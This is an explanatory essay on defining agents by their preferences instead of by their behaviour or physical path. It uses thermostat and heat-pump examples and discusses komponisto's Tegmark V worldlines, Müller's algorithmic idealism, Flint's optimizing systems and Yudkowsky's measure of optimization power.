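# Defining an agent by its preferences rather than by its behaviour or its physical path

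## Path, behaviour and preference as definitions of an agent

In philosophy, economics and computer science, an agent is whatever chooses or acts for the sake of something. People are the standard example. Animals, firms and some machines are candidates, but writers disagree about which qualify because they define agency differently. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) observe that definitions vary with the purposes behind them, and they prefer to speak of several capacities that systems can have to different degrees. In the textbook chapter *Agents*, Poole and Mackworth count anything that acts in an environment as an agent, including the wind and gravity. They distinguish "purposive" agents, which prefer some states of the world to others and try to bring about the ones they prefer most.

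Some writers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they can reason, think an agent is best defined by its preferences, or more exactly by the structure that encodes what it cares about and how much. They treat the body that carries this structure, and what that body happens to do, as secondary. The more familiar, competing approaches are to follow the agent as an object through time, as a physicist would, or to record how it responds to its inputs, as an engineer would.

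### One heater, three descriptions

*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and in between leaves the heat as it is. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and controls an electric heater in a room that starts a winter evening at 17. The heater runs until the room reaches 21, stays off until the room cools to 19, and then starts again, repeating this cycle until morning.

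A description by path lists the physical states that the system passes through: the temperature of the air, the bend of the metal strip inside the thermostat, and the current in the wire, moment by moment. The path is also called a physical trajectory, or a worldline when it is drawn through spacetime. A complete list for one evening contains everything that happened, but not what would have happened if the evening had been warmer or a window had been open. The laws of physics can be used to predict those other cases. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls prediction from a system's constitution and the laws of physics the "physical stance". But then the answer comes from the laws, and the path of the actual evening is only one of their results.

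Agency seems to depend on some facts that a physical path leaves out. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes a card player who loses but made better decisions, and so would probably have won with different cards. Chai and Railton hold that a sponge larva, which swims toward light and dodges threats, differs fundamentally from a grain of sand in a current, even where the two move in similar patterns.

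A description by behaviour can also cover the unplayed hands if it takes the form of a policy, a rule that gives the system's output after each possible history of inputs. Even a thermostat's output depends on past readings as well as the present one. At 20 degrees, the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room last touched 19 or 21. The policy also covers evenings that never happen, such as one on which the room starts at 30 degrees.

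The third description is a preference for 20 degrees: a ranking of room temperatures with 20 at the top, in which a temperature ranks lower the further it lies from 20. No switch or wire appears in it. To get behaviour out of the ranking, one has to add a belief about what the switch does, namely that closing it warms the room. Ranking and belief together yield something close to McCarthy's rule. (They do not quite yield the two-degree band, which calls for a further preference, perhaps against switching the heater too often.)

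On the winter evening all three descriptions fit, and no measurement of the room would favour one over another. They have different implications if someone rewires the heater. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) imagine a change that makes the heater cool the room instead of heating it. Suppose the room is then at 18 degrees, with the switch closed. The path of the ordinary evening has no bearing on what happens next. Under the policy, the thermostat keeps the switch closed because the room is cold, so the room gets colder, the reading never reaches 21, and the switch never opens. The preference for 20 degrees, combined with a correct belief about the new wiring, implies the opposite rule, which is to leave the machine off when the room is cold and run it when the room is hot.

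Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. They conclude that a real thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep following its old rule. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because the designers would probably have built the device differently if they had known its actions would have different effects. Similarly, for most systems that learn from reward, Kenton and colleagues consider the training process an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes.

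The test is useful beyond thermostats because preferences are very easy to ascribe. Abel and colleagues, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), point out that one can credit even a broken thermostat, whose output always sets the room to 20 degrees, with the goal of setting it to 20, and a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. If every object has preferences in this sense, defining agents by their preferences excludes nothing. Kenton and colleagues can answer at least the case of the rock. A rock of just the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so its fit to the supposed goal is an accident.

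That answer applies only if the system is aware of the change, as Kenton and colleagues require, and a thermostat has no way to learn about its wiring. Its failure to adapt therefore has two possible explanations. It may have no preference about temperature and merely follow a rule, or it may have the preference but be unable to revise its belief that a closed switch means warmth. The second explanation sounds far-fetched for a thermostat, but it would be the obvious one for a person who keeps pressing a lift button that doesn't work.

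### Preference ordering, utility and credence

Decision theory has exact terms for these ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as "agent A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, and comparative because it concerns at least two things. A preference ordering combines these comparisons into a ranking of options or outcomes from worse to better.

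Theorists usually require the ranking to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. It is transitive if, whenever the agent ranks X at least as high as Y and Y at least as high as Z, it also ranks X at least as high as Z. The standard argument for transitivity is the "money pump". A collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each preferred exchange, can trade in a circle forever, losing ten cents at every step. Real people violate both conditions, and philosophers dispute how far rationality requires meeting them.

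A utility function assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. For the heater, let the utility of a temperature be minus its distance from 20, so that 20 degrees gets 0, 18 gets −2 and 17 gets −3. Squaring the distances first gives 0, −4 and −9, which keeps the same ranking. As long as the agent knows what each act will bring about, both sets of numbers lead to the same choices.

Under uncertainty it does. A credence is the probability an agent gives to a proposition, a number from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. The orthodox rule for combining credences with utilities is to choose an act with the highest expected utility:

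EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(w, a), summed over all possible worlds w

Here a is an act, P(w) is the agent's credence that w is the actual world, and U(w, a) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in w. The formula averages these utilities across worlds, weighting each by the agent's credence in that world.

In *Decision Theory*, Thoma considers an agent choosing between a year on a boat and a year at home. The agent has credence 0.5 that the boat is seaworthy. A year on the boat has utility 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while a year at home has utility 100 either way. The expected utility of the boat is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110 and that of home is 100, so the agent should choose the boat. Doubling all the utilities and adding 50 changes the expected utilities to 270 and 250 but does not change the decision, which is why theorists attach no meaning to the scale's zero point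 or unit.

The relative sizes of the gaps do matter, because they affect which risks an agent should take. Suppose the heater's owner can have either a room at 18 degrees for certain or an even chance of 20 or 17. With the plain distances, the gamble is worth −1.5 and the certain room −2, so the owner should gamble. With the squared distances, the gamble is worth −4.5 and the certain room −4, so the owner should take the certain room. Two agents can therefore rank all temperatures the same way but differ in how much they care about the differences between them.

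### Beliefs, preferences and matter

An observer who sees someone buy the boat cannot tell from the purchase alone what the buyer believes and wants. The buyer may be Thoma's agent, who is keen on sailing but doubts the hull. Or the buyer may be a lukewarm sailor who trusts the hull, with a credence of 0.9 that the boat is sound and a utility of only 120 for a year on it. Buying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 20 = 110, again compared with 100 for staying at home. Both buyers make the same choice with the same expected utility, though their beliefs and preferences differ. Choices reflect beliefs and preferences together, which is the first difficulty for anyone who wants to define an agent by its preferences alone.

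More observation helps. For example, an even-money bet on the state of the hull would tempt the lukewarm sailor and leave the keen one indifferent, provided that each values the winnings equally whether or not the boat floats. But that is itself an assumption about preferences. McCarthy accepted that beliefs and goals may need to be defined jointly, but he did not expect the ambiguity to cause much trouble in practice. He compared the task to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that a solution is unique, yet rival solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. A thermostat, with three possible beliefs and one goal, is like a very short message, so its ambiguity does not show that we should expect ambiguity everywhere. The comparison also does not establish that people are like messages long enough to have a single solution.

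A second difficulty is that an agent's beliefs and preferences are both physical states of the same system, and nothing in the physics labels which is which. A thermostat set to 20 whose thermometer reads one degree too high keeps the room around 19. So does a thermostat set to 19 with an accurate thermometer. It is natural to say that the first is mistaken about the temperature and that the second has a different goal. But each device contains only metal parts in certain positions, and we call the dial the preference because we know what dials are for.

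The boundary of an agent is just as hard to find. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), object that traditional models of rational action place the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game with a screen for input and a controller for output. A real agent is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it and has no well-defined input and output channels. In the case of the heater, one can ask whether the wire belongs to the thermostat or to the room. McCarthy considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut, and is willing to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because speaking this way may help with the repair. He defends this by distinguishing a broken temperature control system from a mere collection of parts, a distinction he says we draw in our language.

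Preferences and physical mechanisms do not match one to one. Dennett, who uses "the intentional stance" to mean predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires, notes that a thermostat's control mechanism, attached to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so the mechanism alone does not make the goal about temperature. He adds that such substitutions get harder as a system gains more senses and more ways to act, because a complex enough system would detect the change in its surroundings and adjust. Many mechanisms can also share one goal. McCarthy remarks that across possible thermostats, the beliefs we ascribe vary less than the machinery for measuring temperature does. This constancy is much of the appeal of defining an agent by its preferences, since such a definition could identify what stays the same when the agent's substrate, the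 physical material it exists in, changes.

How useful the definition is depends on what "preference" means, and the word has two uses. In the first, to prefer X to Y is to choose X, or to be disposed to choose it, when both are available. In the second, a preference is an inner state, a judgement or evaluation that explains the choice but sometimes fails to produce it. Thoma lists both a disposition to choose and a judgement of choiceworthiness as usual readings, and economists and philosophers still argue over whether observed choices could define preferences. Guala rejects the dichotomy and holds that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs and can have many different physical causes.

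If preferences are only patterns of choice, defining an agent by its preferences amounts to defining it by its behaviour. If they are inner states, the two definitions remain separate, but defenders of the preference definition must explain which arrangements of matter count as caring about something. For a thermostat, the pattern is the regular switching at 19 and 21 degrees, and the inner state, if there is one, is the position of the dial. Poole and Mackworth describe preferences "embedded in the thermostat", which the thermostat arguably does not know it has.

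## Komponisto's worldline, a path fixed by preferences

In *An Agent is a Worldline in Tegmark V*, the pseudonymous writer komponisto (2018) proposed defining an agent as a kind of worldline in which preferences, rather than physical laws, determine the path. In relativity, a worldline is a curve with one point for each moment of an object's existence, and for many purposes physicists can treat an observer as just such a curve. Equations of motion determine its shape. For example, an astronomer can calculate where a comet will be in a century from its position and velocity today and the law of gravity, without considering any preferences.

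Komponisto still describes an agent as a curve determined by equations, but these equations represent the preferences, or "caring structure", of some entity that need not be the physical universe. An agent's preferences determine its path as gravity determines a comet's. The words "need not be" allow for a limiting case in which a stone is an agent whose preferences are the laws of physics.

Path and preference were competing descriptions of the heater, but here the preference generates the path. In ordinary spacetime, the laws of physics already determine what every body does (leaving quantum chance aside), so a second set of equations would be redundant. Komponisto's worldlines therefore run through a much larger space, in which the laws of physics differ from one region to another.

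### Tegmark's four levels and a fifth

The larger space comes from cosmology. Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, sorts theories of parallel universes into four levels:

- Level I consists of regions of space so distant that their light has not reached us. They have the same laws as our region but started from different arrangements of matter. If space is infinite and matter is spread evenly enough, every possible arrangement occurs somewhere, and Tegmark puts the nearest exact copy of you roughly 10^(10^29) metres away.
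- Level II consists of other "bubbles" that formed as the early universe expanded. The fundamental equations are the same there, but the physical constants, the kinds of particle and even the number of dimensions may differ.
- Level III consists of the other branches of the quantum wavefunction. Tegmark thinks it adds no new kinds of world.
- Level IV consists of worlds with different fundamental equations. It rests on the assumption that every mathematical structure exists physically.

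Tegmark's hierarchy ends there because he takes mathematical existence to mean freedom from contradiction, as he explained in an earlier paper, *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* In standard logic, a system that proves both a statement and its negation proves every statement, so an inconsistent world would have no particular character. *String Theory*, a philosophical study, quotes his remark that inconsistent systems are "too trivial" to contain observers.

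People in agent foundations use "Tegmark V" for a collection that contains all the consistent worlds and also the inconsistent ones that Tegmark leaves out. Komponisto mentions inconsistencies such as arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 3, four-sided triangles and, more tentatively, married bachelors.

Komponisto gets there in two steps, and the first leads to level IV. If we ever learned to change our universe's physical laws, our path would cross from one set of laws to another, and the equations describing that path would be "laws of metaphysics". Even if we never learn to do this, the larger space lets us ask what an agent would do under other laws, just as ordinary physics lets us ask where a body would be now if it had started somewhere else.

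The talk of crossing between universes is hard to take literally. In *Parallel Universes*, Tegmark describes level IV universes as "completely separate" and says they need to be considered together only when predicting your own future, since "you" may exist in more than one. A universe whose laws change at midnight is also still one mathematical structure, with a longer law. One reader of komponisto's post made a similar point, that any consistent map of consistent worlds is another member of level IV. These objections to crossing do not affect the comparison between laws.

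The step to level V comes from agents that reason about programs, including their own. Suppose a heating controller decides whether to heat or wait by working out what would follow from each. The controller is a deterministic program, so it is a mathematical fact, like 7 × 8 = 56, that its output for today's temperature reading is "heat". To evaluate waiting, the controller has to assume that the same program with the same reading outputs "wait", which is as impossible as 7 × 8 = 57. In standard logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the controller could prove both that waiting would freeze the room and that it would keep the room at 20 degrees.

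*Embedded Agency* lists a closely related obstacle, which is that an agent inside its environment has to reason about itself and cannot treat the environment as a function from its possible actions to results. Komponisto concludes that reasoning about agency is equivalent to reasoning about what would happen if mathematics were different. In "paraconsistent" logics, one contradiction does not make everything provable, but komponisto does not adopt such a logic or offer another way to distinguish the impossible worlds from one another.

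Komponisto's short post also doesn't explain the "obscure theoretical reasons" he gives for deliberately avoiding the words "values" and "goals". More importantly, he compares preferences to equations of motion but includes no equation and never writes down a preference that serves as one.

### A heat pump with crossed wires

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems, can supply the missing equation. Suppose a heat pump can either warm or cool a perfectly insulated room. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room exceeds 20, and let u be the pump's setting, positive for heating and negative for cooling. The room's temperature changes at the rate

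x′ = bu

where b is 1 if the pump has the correct wiring. The preference takes the form of a cost that the pump should keep as low as possible:

J = ∫ (4x² + u²) dt, from now on without end

The term 4x² is a penalty for distance from 20 degrees, and u² is a penalty for effort. With b = 1, u is the same as x′, and a little algebra gives the best rule:

4x² + u² = (u + 2x)² − 4xu = (u + 2x)² − 2 d(x²)/dt

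If the room settles at 20 degrees, as it must for the total cost to be finite, the last term adds up over the whole future to twice the square of the starting deviation, whatever the pump does. The pump can influence only (u + 2x)², which is never negative, so its best rule is u = −2x, which keeps that term at zero.

Under this rule x′ = −2x, and the deviation shrinks as e^(−2t). If t is in hours and the room starts at 21 degrees, it will be at 20.135 degrees an hour later. The equation of motion comes from a preference, as komponisto's definition requires. It also describes a very light weight on a spring in thick oil, drifting back to its resting point, so an observer who had only the curve could not tell whether it came from a preference or from friction.

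The difference appears if someone crosses the wires, so that b = −1 and the heating setting cools the room. A pump that keeps to its old rule now produces x′ = 2x. The deviation grows from 1 degree to 7.39 degrees in an hour, and the room reaches 27.39. But if we minimise the same cost J under the new law, the best rule is u = 2x, which again gives x′ = −2x and a temperature of 20.135 after an hour. The best argument for defining an agent by its preferences is that we can use J to work out what an agent that wants 20 degrees would do under the new law, which we can't do from the old path or the old rule. Kenton and colleagues test for the same ability by asking whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects.

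The example also shows a gap in the definition, because one preference is compatible with two very different paths. J contains no information about the wires, so the pump has to get it elsewhere. If the pump's belief about its wiring is true, the room ends the hour at 20.135 degrees whichever way the wires run. If the belief is false, the room ends at 27.39 degrees.

The pump could learn from its mistake, since a room that warms up when it should be cooling is good evidence of crossed wires. If the pump corrects itself after six minutes, the room will be at 20.2 degrees by the end of the hour. If it takes half an hour, the room will be back at 21, where it started. How quickly it learns depends on its sensors, its memory and its initial beliefs, none of which appear in J. Preferences therefore fix a path only together with beliefs and the laws that actually hold. One could try to include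 the beliefs in the preferences, as Wei Dai and Scott Garrabrant do when they interpret the weight on each possible world as how much the agent cares about it, but a path through level V would need such weights for impossible worlds too.

### Working back from behaviour to preferences

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman reversed the problem by asking whether a given rule for steering a linear system minimises some cost, and if so, which. He considered quadratic costs such as J and showed that some rules steer a system successfully without minimising any such cost.

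Suppose deviations grow by themselves, so that x′ = x + u. The rule u = −1.5x turns this into x′ = −0.5x, and the deviations die away. But an agent that minimises a cost of the form qx² + u², with q above zero, would never follow this rule, because it would always push back harder than u = −2x. Ascribing preferences of this form therefore rules out some behaviour, unlike ascribing to the rock the "goal" of rolling downhill.

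It has content only because Kalman restricted the kinds of cost. Without any restriction, the cost could be (u + 1.5x)², which is zero whenever the system follows the weaker rule and positive otherwise. Every rule minimises some cost of this kind, because a cost can always penalise departures from the rule itself. But an agent with this "preference" would go on following the rule after someone crossed its wires, so the preference adds nothing to a description of its behaviour.

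Even a rule that minimises one reasonable cost may also minimise others. Suppose a second heat pump has the cost (1 + x²)(4x² + u²), which gives extra weight to large deviations. The algebra used for J gives the same best rule, u = −2x with the correct wiring and u = 2x with crossed wires, so the two pumps would follow identical paths under either wiring.

The two pumps would choose differently if they had to choose between risks. The lowest total cost from a starting deviation of x is 2x² for the first pump and 2x² + x⁴ for the second. Suppose each can start either 1 degree off, or with an even chance of being 0 or 1.4 degrees off. For the first pump, the average cost is 1.96 with the gamble and 2 with the certain start, so it should gamble. For the second, the average cost is 3.88 with the gamble and 3 with the certain start, so it should not. Someone who defines agents by their preferences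 can reasonably say that these are two different agents despite their identical worldlines, but that contradicts komponisto's formula, on which the agent *is* the worldline. To keep the formula, one would have to include the choice between gambles in the path.

### Does a particle that minimises action have preferences?

Physics also has a minimisation principle. The "action" of a moving particle is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over time. To get from one given point to another in a given time, the particle takes a path for which the action is stationary, meaning that a slight change in the path barely changes the action. This is often the path of least action, but not always. For instance, a weight bobbing on a spring for more than half a cycle does not minimise its action.

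When the heat pump is wired correctly, J equals the action of a frictionless ball of mass 2 on a hill whose peak is at x = 0, with potential energy −4x². If the ball starts at x = 1 and rolls uphill at speed 2, it has just enough energy to approach the top, and its position follows e^(−2t), the same curve as the room's temperature. So if minimising J amounts to caring about 20 degrees, it seems the ball must care about the top of the hill.

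There are two reasons to resist this conclusion. First, the principle of least action takes the end of the path as given. A ball that starts slightly faster rolls over the top and down the other side, and its path obeys the principle too. The heat pump's cost function makes 20 degrees the best final temperature from any starting temperature, but the ball's action does not make the hilltop a better endpoint than any other.

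The other reason is that we could change the pump's wiring and leave J alone, but the ball has nothing comparable to hold constant when the law changes. If the hill becomes a valley, the potential energy changes, and so does the action, because the action is the law of motion in another form. A preference has to be separable from the laws it works with, and this also counts against treating a stone as an agent whose preferences are the laws of physics.

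We could easily separate the pump's law from its cost because we wrote them on different lines. Nothing in a real pump, or in the thermostat, marks which part is the law and which is the cost.

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, also deny that an elementary particle is an agent, but for a different reason. They define an agent as a system that processes information by modelling its surroundings, in a way that informs its later interactions with them. An elementary particle has no parts to organise information with, so it cannot model anything. Four electrons together might be able to, and a footnote allows that even a single electron could qualify in principle, if it could categorise its surroundings using its position and spin. Their criterion is closer to belief than to preference, which is what J lacked.

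### Objections from readers of the post

Several readers questioned the definition in the comments. One doubted that an agent has the shape of a line. This reader argued that a single moment of an observer's experience exists in many locations at once, each with many possible pasts and futures, and so preferred to think of the moment as a "chorus" of locations. Komponisto replied that a location in the intended space is itself a moment of experience, so the whole chorus counts as one point. He added that "Tegmark V" referred to an "interpretation-type" rather than a specific mathematical object.

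This reply reduces the many copies of a moment to one point, but it does not show that the points form a line. As Tegmark observes about level I, copies of you with identical pasts will usually diverge eventually, so a single point can have many successors. The agent's preferences might select among these successors when its own actions make the difference, but they cannot when the copies diverge by chance, such as when a coin lands differently in two places.

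Another reader objected that a worldline needs a fairly restricted structure, which level IV does not have, let alone level V. In relativity, the structure of spacetime determines which events are close together and how much time passes along a curve, but it is unclear what would make the world where 1 + 1 = 3 a neighbour of ours. Tegmark faces a milder version of this difficulty, since a multiverse theory can't be tested until it has a way of assigning probabilities across worlds, and for some of these theories that problem is unsolved. The heat pump avoids the difficulty only because its two worlds differ in a single number, b.

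Komponisto's only reply in the thread was about the chorus. A third reader thought he had things backwards, because level V is a cognitive process and is therefore inside the agent, not the other way round. The example of the heating controller supports this. Before it finishes its calculation, the controller considers the possibility that its program outputs "wait", just as someone who has not yet multiplied 7 by 8 can wonder whether the answer is 57. It is never in a world where the program outputs "wait". Komponisto's argument concerns the *models* that agents build of mathematical truths, and it shows at most that agents need to represent impossible worlds.

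A defender could answer that the space is only a means of description, just as physicists describe a pendulum as a path through a space of possible positions and velocities without claiming that the pendulum is inside that space. The definition would then not require Tegmark's other universes to exist, so it would avoid objections such as Aaronson's, in *This review of Max Tegmark’s book also occurs infinitely often*, that the hypothesis behind level IV is "devoid of content". But the pendulum actually has each position and velocity on its path, while an agent only supposes that it is in an impossible world. The analogy therefore holds for the agent's real history but not for the part of the space that level V adds.

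A further question was why anyone should think of an agent in this way, rather than as something that reasons about counterfactuals and is uncertain about logic. A partial answer is that the simpler definition leaves out preferences, which Komponisto's requires. A program that forecasts floods under different rainfall scenarios reasons about counterfactuals, but it need not have any preference about the river's level. This answer doesn't explain why the definition needs the worldline or the impossible worlds, since one could add preferences to the simpler definition without mentioning either.

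Komponisto had defended unusual definitions in an essay the day before. He argued that mathematicians often give an old word a new meaning that barely resembles the old one, and that the new definition is justified if it makes proofs shorter. His example was the modern definition of a topological space, which he thinks captures what people should have meant by "space" all along. This is a fair defence of redefining "agent", and it persuaded at least one doubter to accept the unusual usage. But the worldline definition has not yet met Komponisto's own standard, because the post does not use it to prove anything.

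### Müller's observers without preferences

A more recent theory in physics has a similar structure but no role for preferences. Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, proposed that physics should start by asking what an observer ought to expect to experience next, instead of what the world is like. His *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) develops the idea from two postulates. The first is that everything that can be said about an agent at a given moment, including what can be inferred about its past and future, depends on its "self state", an abstract pattern of information. The second is that the agent will next be in another self state, with probabilities that match the predictions of a universal method of induction, one that extrapolates regularities in any of a wide range of possible environments.

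In Müller's simplest model, a self state is a string of zeros and ones that grows one digit at a time. If the string so far is 01010101, induction favours 0 as the next digit, so the agent's next self state will probably end in 0. Müller does not assume an ordinary external world, but argues that agents will usually seem to live in one with simple laws, because regularities in their self states tend to continue.

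Müller's treatment of copies resembles komponisto's reply about the chorus. When many exact copies of an agent exist, Müller says that the agent is the pattern they all share, not one of the copies, unsure which one it is. Both writers thus treat an agent as a series of moments instead of a body in space, and both need a law that leads from each moment to the next. Komponisto says that this law represents what the agent cares about, while Müller's law is a rule of prediction.

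Komponisto's law leaves out what the agent expects, and the heat pump with crossed wires shows why that matters. Müller's postulates leave out what the agent wants. Müller also doesn't treat agents as basic, since only a small subset of his patterns describe agents. Two people who differ only in what they want must still have different self states, because the self state includes everything about them. Their preferences are therefore somewhere in the pattern, but the postulates give no way to tell which digits encode them.

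## Flint's optimizing systems and the physical trajectory

Komponisto and Müller both gave up the idea that an agent is a body in space. Alex Flint keeps the body but defines goal-directed change without referring to beliefs, goals or an agent. His essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) describes such change, from a ball rolling into a valley to a crew building a house, using only physical states and the laws that govern how they change.

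The heater's physical path on a single winter evening did not show what it would have done on other evenings. Flint accounts for those cases in physical terms by considering every path that starts within some region of possible states.

### Basins, targets and disturbances

A system's configuration space contains every possible arrangement of its parts. Flint calls a system an optimizing system if it tends to end up in one of a few arrangements from anywhere in a much larger set, even if something disturbs it along the way. The few arrangements are the "target configuration set", and the larger set is the "basin of attraction".

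A ball in a valley is an optimizing system. The basin is all the places in the valley where the ball could start, and the targets are the lowest points. If you push the ball uphill, it rolls down again. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. Billiard balls aren't one either. They always come to rest, but moving one mid-play changes where they all stop, so they have no fixed target.

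Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions of optimization would absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer, since it keeps water molecules in the small region inside the bottle. Flint's definition excludes the cap because the molecules have to be in the bottle already. The target set is as large as the basin of attraction, and a molecule outside has no tendency to return.

Flint's tree example uses a sealed cube, 100 metres on each side, with soil at the bottom and air above. Most arrangements of the atoms in the cube are a uniform haze. A tiny fraction contain a living tree, and an even smaller fraction contain one that has grown as large as it can. If the cube starts with a seed, a sapling or even a stump, its atoms move toward an arrangement in that last group. Cutting off a branch changes which full-grown tree results, but not the tendency to produce one.

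Flint describes a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess x to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If you overwrite the guess with another positive number while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Overwriting it with −1 moves the system into a neighbouring basin, and the program ends at −1.414, which also reduces the expression to zero. Flint's statement that any number will do as a first guess is therefore not quite right.

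Flint then adds a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley. The target is the same as before, but a wall across the slope would stop a ball rolling on its own, whereas a capable robot would lift the ball over it. Flint calls the system with the robot more robust because it can withstand more kinds of disturbance, though he regards the difference as one of degree. The robot also brings new weaknesses, since flipping a single bit in its memory may disable it.

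This scheme can describe the heat pump with crossed wires without referring to its cost function, by treating the crossing as another disturbance. The crossed-wire arrangements are inside the pump's basin if it relearns its rule and outside it otherwise.

### Why Flint leaves out the agent

In the valley, it is easy to tell the robot, which does the optimizing, from the ball, which it optimizes. Flint calls this feature "duality" and argues that many optimizing systems lack it. A tree's DNA, for example, isn't a separate part that does the optimizing, because altering the DNA of one cell barely affects the tree's growth, and DNA can do nothing without the machinery of the cell. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it isn't one of the things in the cube.

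Filan had also asked whether a person's liver optimizes for money, since someone whose liver failed would soon stop earning. Flint compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. In his view, the person and the economy together tend toward a higher bank balance, and the liver is necessary for that, but no single part has to be the optimizer.

Flint gives a similar answer to the claim that optimization requires an intention. He says we see ourselves as having a central mind with central intentions and project this onto other systems. Most optimizing systems have no such mind, and he thinks our own are less centralized than we suppose, though he does not argue for this in the essay. He also hopes that starting from whole systems will avoid the puzzles that Demski and Garrabrant found in models that place the agent outside its environment.

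In a critical review published with the essay, the reviewer objects that Flint's definition is just the standard definition of an attractor in dynamical systems. The reviewer considers the clause about disturbances redundant, since a system that has moved to another point in its basin of attraction will reach the target anyway. The more serious complaint is that the definition omits learning, which lets an agent steer a whole class of worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. Without this condition, the reviewer argues, the definition counts bacteria as optimizing for infection and global warming as optimizing for higher temperatures.

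Flint can partly reply that a pump's wiring is a physical fact, so a pump that can learn about its wiring has a wider basin than one that can't. This reply does not cover worlds with different laws, because a configuration space has only one set of laws. It also does not distinguish learning from other ways of coping with a fault. A pump with a relay that automatically reverses crossed wires could have the same basin as one that discovers the problem from experience.

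The review also notes that a target set divides outcomes into good and bad, while a utility function has many grades. Flint acknowledges that his own example of the bank balance has no natural cut-off. Suppose two robots both carry the ball to the valley floor, but if the floor floods, one takes it to the north ledge and the other to the south. As long as the floor stays dry, the robots have the same target, though they rank the ledges differently. To capture the difference, Flint would need a separate target set for each circumstance, and a full list of those would be close to a preference ordering.

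### Eight bits for a ball and a planner

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with the ranking instead. To measure how much optimization went into an outcome, one counts all the possible outcomes, counts those that rank at least as high as the actual one, and takes a logarithm:

optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

Suppose we divide the valley into 1,024 equal cells and rank them by height, with the four cells of the flat valley floor tied for best. If the ball rolls from any cell to the floor, the optimization power is log₂(1,024 ÷ 4) = log₂ 256 = 8 bits. If a robot plans a route and carries the ball to the floor, the optimization power is also 8 bits, because the score measures only how small a target the process hit.

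If the ball gets stuck behind a wall, and 256 cells are at least as low as the one it is in, its score falls to log₂(1,024 ÷ 256) = 2 bits. The planner takes the ball over the wall and still scores 8 bits. Flint tests for this kind of difference, looking at how robust the process is rather than how improbable its result is.

Yudkowsky's number also depends on the ranking, so the path alone does not determine it. If higher cells are better, every cell is at least as good as the floor, and the same descent scores log₂(1,024 ÷ 1,024) = 0 bits. Using a ranking does not imply that the ball has preferences. *Order-theoretic optimization* cautions that such an ordering can be called a "preference" ordering even if the system contains no optimizer, and so "no one" for whom a state is better.

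The score also depends on how we divide the cells. If we split each of the four floor cells into four and leave the rest whole, there are 1,036 cells, 16 of them on the floor, and the score drops to about 6 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* raises a similar worry about the common explanation that a one-in-a-million result would take a million random tries, since it is unclear what counts as a random try. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a default probability distribution, which can represent what would happen if nobody acted. But in an open valley the ball would roll to the floor by itself, so by that standard the planner achieves nothing until someone builds the wall. Flint doesn't have to choose a default, because he never has to imagine the system without the agent.

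Yudkowsky has a test for when ascribing preferences is worthwhile. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence. We could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, but describing what it wanted takes as long as listing the results. Such a hypothesis is useful only if it shortens our description of what we observe, including later observations, and no simpler description does as well. If a coin always lands heads, saying so is enough, and adding that the coin *wants* to land heads gains nothing.

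In Yudkowsky's view, talk of optimization is most useful when we can't predict a system's steps after we disturb it but can still predict its narrow final result. We can easily calculate the ball's route. With the planner, we may not know whether it will go over the wall or around it, yet still be confident that the ball will end up on the floor. Yudkowsky calls this an epistemic criterion, because a sufficiently powerful mind could calculate the planner's steps too and would not need to mention preferences. The difference between the ball and the planner therefore depends partly on how much the observer can calculate.

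### Changing the target

Another of Flint's measures, retargetability, seems to reflect a difference in the systems themselves. A system is retargetable if a microscopic physical change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. No comparably small change to a valley will make the ball roll somewhere else. Flint considers the tree an intermediate case, because giving its leaves a new shape would require changing the genes in all of its cells at once.

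Retargetability may be a reason to bring preferences back. If a small change to one part of the robot changes its target but leaves its skills intact, whatever is stored in that part looks very much like a preference structure. Flint says that such changes "may point to a concept with some similarity to that of an agent".

The biologist Michael Levin makes practical use of the same idea in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), which orders systems by how one can change their behaviour. To change a mechanical clock, you have to understand and rebuild its workings. With a simple thermostat-like circuit, you only need to know how to rewrite the setpoint, the value that the circuit maintains, and the circuit will then maintain the new value. Animals respond to rewards and punishments, and people also respond to arguments.

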